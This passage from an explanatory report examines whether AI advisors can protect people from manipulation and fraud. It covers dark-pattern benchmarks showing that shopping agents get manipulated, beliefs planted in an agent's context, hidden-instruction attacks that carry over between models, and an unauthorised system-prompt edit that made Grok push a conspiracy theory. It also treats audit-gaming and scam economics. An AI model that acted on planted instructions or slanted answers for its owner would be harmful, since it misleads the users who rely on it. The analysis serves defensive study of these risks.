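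AI agents that browse and shop for people also encounter persuasive design, such as false urgency or a hard-to-find cancel button. Three tests measured how often these designs work on the agents.

| Test | Result for AI agents | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| *DECEPTICON* (2025) | Manipulated in over 70% of tasks | Manipulated in 31% to 33% |
| *SusBench* (2025) | The best agent avoided 68.3% of tricks | Avoided 67.5% |
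| *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) | Fell for the two most effective kinds of trick 52.2% and 47.9% of the time | Not reported |

The tests gave conflicting results on whether agents are easier to manipulate than people, perhaps because they used different tricks and agents. In *DECEPTICON*, larger models and those that reasoned more were manipulated more often, and in the last test the most susceptible agents were among the best at completing their tasks. Developers therefore can't count on general improvements in AI to solve the problem.

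Persuasion might also affect an agent's later work on an unrelated subject, which Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) call persuasion propagation. They argued with agents about a controversial issue and then gave them a separate task, such as researching ways to quit smoking. Agents that had heard the argument spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more domains than agents that had a neutral conversation first.

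These figures are weak evidence of harm. Agents with no previous conversation took 83 seconds on average, compared with 96 after persuasion and 61 after the neutral conversation, so the neutral conversation changed their behaviour more than the persuasion did. Agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably change more afterwards.

In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues wrote a belief directly into the agent's context. Agents that accepted the belief made 3.2 searches on average, while those that rejected it made 4.4. An advisor that searches less might miss the page that exposes a fraud. However, these were small models, and fewer searches do not always lead to a worse answer.

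### Pressure from the owner

An assistant's owner can change its answers directly, without having to trick it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to X users who had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its maker, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require more checks before anyone could change them and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

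One edit had altered the answers of Grok, which people were using to check facts. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place. A change that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, and one that only altered which facts Grok mentioned first would have been harder still. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders spot crude changes, but it doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, and readers have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

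Owners also have commercial reasons to interfere. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that promoted sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. A company that earned a commission on such sales would lose money by attaching a good warden to its own assistant, and would have a reason to block other people's wardens. But a well-known company also has a reputation to protect, and xAI's promises after the Grok episode suggest that exposure can force an owner to respond.

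Independent auditors can look for interference by regularly asking an assistant the same questions, but they need to ask many. Suppose an owner slants one answer in every 100. An auditor who asks 30 random questions, the number in NPR's test, has a 74% chance of seeing no slanted answers. With 300 questions, the chance falls to 5%. Auditors also need to repeat each question, because answers vary. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, some answers presented the capture as fact and others reported finding no evidence for it.

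Companies can respond to an audit by changing only the results that auditors checked. After NPR told Microsoft which queries its AI summaries had got wrong, those queries no longer produced a summary. That protects anyone who asks the same thing, but it doesn't show that the summaries became more reliable. Auditors could test whether they did by keeping some of their questions secret.

Users can escape the owner's control by running an open model on their own device, where no company can quietly change it. A small model might be good enough, since weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones in the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues. But it would need regular updates to keep up with manipulators, and whoever supplied the updates would have some of the control that the user had tried to escape.

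Interference by owners also helps people who want to discredit the tools. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes arguments on X in which one side triumphantly posts Grok's answer and the other accuses Grok of bias or foreign influence. It warns that networks of fake accounts could amplify such accusations. A manipulator who can't deceive a fact-checker may still gain by persuading people to ignore it, and incidents like the one in May 2025 make the accusations easier to believe.

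### Are manipulators reacting to the tools?

In most known attempts to influence chatbots, manipulators seem to be following their audience. People now ask chatbots the questions they used to type into search engines, and Russian propaganda had already appeared in search results for years. The Hanover Institute's website seems to have run on a commercial platform that helps companies get ChatGPT and other chatbots to cite them. Advertisers would pay for that service even if nobody used a chatbot to check facts. The Talarico video may not have been aimed at chatbots.

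The clearest attacks on the tools' ability to protect people, such as rewording a claim to fool a fact-checker, come from researchers. Manipulators could start making such attacks if specialised wardens become common. A warden doesn't bring a manipulator an audience, so the only reason to attack one is that it obstructs the manipulation. Hidden instructions written for wardens would therefore be good evidence of an arms race, while more planted articles would not.

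### One tool or several

If everyone relies on one tool, a single successful attack reaches them all. Whether several competing tools would be safer depends on how many of them the same attack works on. In the contest model, suppose deceiving all the users of a single tool is worth 100 to a manipulator, and the tool's maker spends 100 on defence. The manipulator stays away. If the users and the defence budget are instead split equally among five tools, and each requires a separate attack, the manipulator faces a defence of 20 for a prize of 20 and still stays away. But if one attack works on all five, the manipulator faces a defence of 20 for a prize of 100, and will spend about 25 and succeed 55% of the time.

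Some attacks do carry over to other models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies for writing hidden instructions that worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on models from several companies. However, 95 of the attacks that succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen failed on every closed model. The makers of rival tools could offset their smaller budgets by sharing the attacks they discover. The competition did some of this sharing when it gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open ones.

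Planted sources carry over from one chatbot to another more easily, because different chatbots search the same web. Suppose a user asks three chatbots about a false story, and each has a 25% chance of repeating it. All three would repeat it only 1.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but they could do so 25% of the time if they all relied on the same planted page. Their agreement would then make the story more convincing. Comparing answers is therefore least useful for new stories, because the chatbots all have the same few sources.

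Competing tools offer the most protection against interference by an owner, since an edit to Grok's system prompt does not affect ChatGPT or Claude. But people lose that protection if one company supplies most of the checks they see. On X, Grok answers users' questions about posts and drafts many of the Community Notes, so a bias in Grok could affect both. Volunteers must approve the notes before they appear, but not Grok's direct replies.

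## What happens to people without protection

A manipulator who can't get past a protective tool can look for someone who doesn't have one. How much this harms people without protection depends largely on whether manipulators can tell who they are. Manipulators who can identify them may concentrate on them. Those who can't will waste attempts on people with protection, which makes manipulation less worthwhile and may help everyone.

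The fraudster in the earlier profit example spends $11,000 to write to a million people, fools 20,000 of them and earns $1 from each. Suppose the fraudster does this every month in a country of two million people, and half the population then gets an advisor that stops every attempt.

If the fraudster can see who has an advisor, they send all the messages to the million people without one. The campaign still fools 20,000 people, and the monthly risk to each unprotected person doubles from 1% to 2%. If the fraudster can't see who has an advisor, half the messages go to people who do. The campaign fools 10,000 people and loses $1,000, so the fraudster quits, and even people without an advisor are safe. But if only 30% of people had an advisor, the fraudster would still make $3,000, and the other 70% would be as exposed as before.

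### Hidden trackers in American cars

Lojack, a device for recovering stolen cars, provides evidence of both effects. It is a small radio transmitter hidden in the car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. American cars with Lojack carried no sticker, so thieves couldn't tell which ones had it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities that had Lojack, and by less in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that thefts had fallen by 50% in Boston since Lojack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles. Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, so a general decline in crime is unlikely to explain these falls, though other causes may have contributed.

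Every three Lojacks in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had the hidden device, so it protected other cars too, and owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the benefit. This gave them too little reason to buy Lojack, even though in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an extra device was up to 15 times its cost.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that fitting Lojack to only 2% of cars cut theft by 60%, according to Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013). One reason is that the signal from a single stolen car may lead the police to the workshop where a gang dismantles the cars it steals. If 2% of a city's cars have Lojack, a gang that steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one car with the device. In Los Angeles, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

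A warden that only sends its user private notes would not have this effect. If 2% of people had one, at most 2% of a fraudster's attempts would fail because of it. To work like Lojack, a warden would have to report what it found. Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people, 20 of them have a warden, and each warden has a 30% chance of recognising and reporting the fraud. The chance of at least one report is then 99.9%. A report would protect the other 980 people only if someone acted on it quickly, and it would deter the fraudster only if it made them lose something hard to replace, such as a bank account.

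### Visible trackers in Mexico

Starting in 2001, Ford put Lojack in some new models in four Mexican states. Its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which models to avoid and where. Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to estimate how thefts changed when the programme began, allowing for existing trends in each state.

| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change |
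|---|---|---|
| Cars with Lojack, in the four states | 247 | −119 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (not significant) |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (not significant) |

The risk of theft fell by 48% for cars with Lojack and rose by 52% for the same models in states without the programme. In those states within 320 kilometres, it rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that thieves were supplying a market for parts, so they needed particular models and went to other states to find them.

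The 22 extra thefts are 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented, so most of the prevented thefts did not shift to the same models. But thieves may have switched to other models, and the estimates for those are very uncertain. For other models in other states, the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 138 thefts a year, which would have cancelled out the whole benefit.

Thieves did not need to be sure that a particular car had a working tracker. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Theft was 51% lower in a car's first year and still 44% lower in its second. Thieves may not have known that owners could drop the service, or a 60% chance of being tracked may have been enough to deter them.

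Ford had hoped that Lojack would help it sell more cars, but the models with Lojack did not gain market share, and Ford ended the programme in 2006. Including a warden as standard might likewise not help a phone maker sell more phones.

### Whether police patrols move crime elsewhere

Extra policing in small, high-crime areas seems to benefit nearby streets more often than it pushes crime into them, even though patrols are easy to see and offenders could move. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies of such policing. Forty tests also measured crime nearby, and in 29 of them the surrounding streets tended to benefit too. The other 11 results pointed towards displacement, but only one of these, from foot patrols in Philadelphia, was statistically significant.

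This is reassuring only about areas right beside the patrols, because most of the tests covered no others. They would have missed criminals who moved further away or switched to a different crime. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that this makes displacement very hard to detect.

A larger experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. Their confidence intervals rule out a total fall in crime of more than 2% to 3%, although homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city. Braga and colleagues suspect that the extra policing also affected the comparison streets, because many were next to treated ones, but Blattman and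 colleagues chose statistical methods meant to handle such spillovers.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that police presence may prevent a crime of passion altogether, while someone with a lasting motive goes elsewhere. Fraud is a calculated crime, and a fraudster needs only a different list of addresses to switch targets. Displacement is therefore probably a bigger risk for online fraud than for most of the street crime in the review.

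### Why scammers tell unlikely stories

Some scammers find unprotected people without knowing anything about them. In one scam, a stranger writes from Nigeria about a fortune stuck in a bank and eventually asks for money to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why scammers keep using a story that so many people recognise. On one website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

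Herley argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply takes the scammer hours of correspondence. Someone who exchanges messages for a week and then becomes suspicious has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so most of those who reply are credulous enough to pay. A more plausible story would attract more victims but also far more people who back out, and the scammer would earn less.

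Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails make money. Beginners may copy the Nigerian story because it takes little effort and worked in the past, while better scammers earn more with other stories. Herley's explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has properly tested it.

Herley's model also shows how people without protection might benefit when potential victims become rare. Suppose a successful attempt earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker is good but not perfect at picking out likely victims. If a tenth of the population would fall for the scam, an attacker maximizing profit cheats 8.2% of the population. If only a hundredth would, the attacker cheats 0.34%. The number of actual victims falls 24-fold when the number of potential victims falls tenfold, because the attacker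 can profitably target only the most promising people and so never contacts many who would have fallen for the scam.

This benefit depends on the attacker being unable to tell who is vulnerable. An AI advisor that tells its user to ignore the first message would protect that user, but it could undermine the benefit. Like the absurd story, it would screen out poor targets, leaving the scammer with replies mainly from people who have no advisor.

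### Wasting the scammer's time

An advisor could instead keep the scammer busy. Herley proposes adding targets that look promising but never pay. Some volunteers already do this by luring scammers into long, pointless conversations.

For example, suppose a scam attracts 1,000 replies, each reply costs the scammer $20 in labour, and 30 people eventually pay $1,000. The scammer takes in $30,000, spends $20,000 and makes $10,000. If 600 more replies come from people or programs that only pretend to be interested, labour costs rise to $32,000 and the scam loses $2,000. To avoid a loss, the scammer needs at least 2% of replies to lead to a payment, and the fake replies have cut that share from 3% to 1.9%.

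AI could pose as scam victims cheaply. Wachowiak and colleagues paid 6.5 cents per conversation for their simulations. At that price, 600 decoys would cost $39, though a convincing decoy might need a much longer conversation. An absurd story would not screen out these decoys, so the scammer would need another test, such as a video call or a request for identification. Some real victims would then drop out too, as customers of the spam-advertised pharmacies did.

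However, scammers can use AI too. If a chatbot answered replies for 50 cents each, wiping out the scam's profit would take 59,000 decoys instead of 500. The decoys would still cost less than $4,000, but someone would have to run far more of them, and against many scams at once.

Cheap replies would also remove the reason for telling an absurd story. Suppose a more plausible story attracts 10,000 replies and 100 payments. With human labour, the scammer spends $200,000 to collect $100,000. With the chatbot, the replies cost $5,000 and the profit is $95,000, compared with $29,500 for the absurd story. People who are a little wary have been safe partly because persuading them took too much work. If Herley is right, AI could make them worth pursuing.

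### Who would have an AI advisor

There seems to be no direct evidence on what manipulators do to people who lack an AI advisor when others have one. Wardens are still mostly experimental, so manipulators have no large group of users to avoid. The rest of this section is inference from the evidence on cars, patrols and scams.

It is also unclear who relies on AI fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues counted 1.5 million requests on X, all in English, but the count doesn't show the users' age or income. If advisors cost money, poorer people will probably be the first to go without, just as 40% of the Mexican owners dropped Lojack when they had to pay for it. If people have to install an advisor themselves, those less comfortable with software will miss out, probably including many older people. Speakers of smaller languages may have to wait longer for a good advisor, while fraudsters can already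 use chatbots to translate scams.

Fraudsters who switched to targeting poorer people would earn less from each victim, which might limit how many switch. But losing $500 can harm a poor household more than losing $5,000 harms a rich one, so the total harm could rise even if the total amount stolen fell.

### Whether manipulators could tell

A warden's notes are private, so a stranger can't tell at first whether someone has a warden. But the notes also suggest actions to the user, and a manipulator may notice if the user suddenly asks for proof or says they will call their bank. The manipulator could test for a warden by making an obviously false claim early on and dropping anyone who questions it. This would also screen out cautious people who have no warden, so the people left would be both unprotected and trusting.

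Some manipulators could tell who has a warden. Websites can already detect ad blockers, and might similarly detect a warden that runs in the browser. The company that owns an assistant could know which users had connected a warden to it. If one phone maker included a warden as standard, its customers would be like the owners of the Ford models, and fraudsters who could identify the phone might turn to people with other brands. Offering the same warden on every brand would make it harder for them to pick out unprotected people.

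### How many people would need protection

If manipulators can't tell who has an advisor, the share of people who would need one before manipulation stopped paying is

share = (1 − break-even success rate ÷ current success rate) ÷ e

where e is the fraction of otherwise successful attempts that the advisor stops. For the warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested, e was 0.54.

| Manipulator's revenue compared with costs | Share needed if the advisor stops everything | Share needed if it stops 54% |
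|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% | 37% |
| 1.8 times | 45% | 84% |
| 5 times | 80% | Protecting everyone is not enough |

Fewer than a third of internet users have an ad blocker, even though ad blockers are usually free and have an obvious benefit every day. If the same share of people had a perfect advisor, only manipulators with thin profit margins would quit. If they had the tested warden instead, even the manipulator in the first row would carry on. The Storm botnet's owner could have lost four-fifths of deliveries before losing money, roughly like the manipulator in the last row.

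These thresholds assume that the manipulator's costs stay the same and that the warden works as well as it did against a manipulator who hadn't prepared for it. They also don't apply when manipulators can identify unprotected people and pay for each attempt separately. These manipulators can skip everyone with an advisor and make the same profit on each remaining target, so their total profit falls as protection spreads, but manipulation stays profitable until very few targets are left.

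A government that wants to influence an election may not need to make a profit. It also can't move to another country, as the Mexican thieves moved to other states, because it needs votes in that particular election. If it can tell which undecided voters have no advisor, it can spend its whole budget on them.
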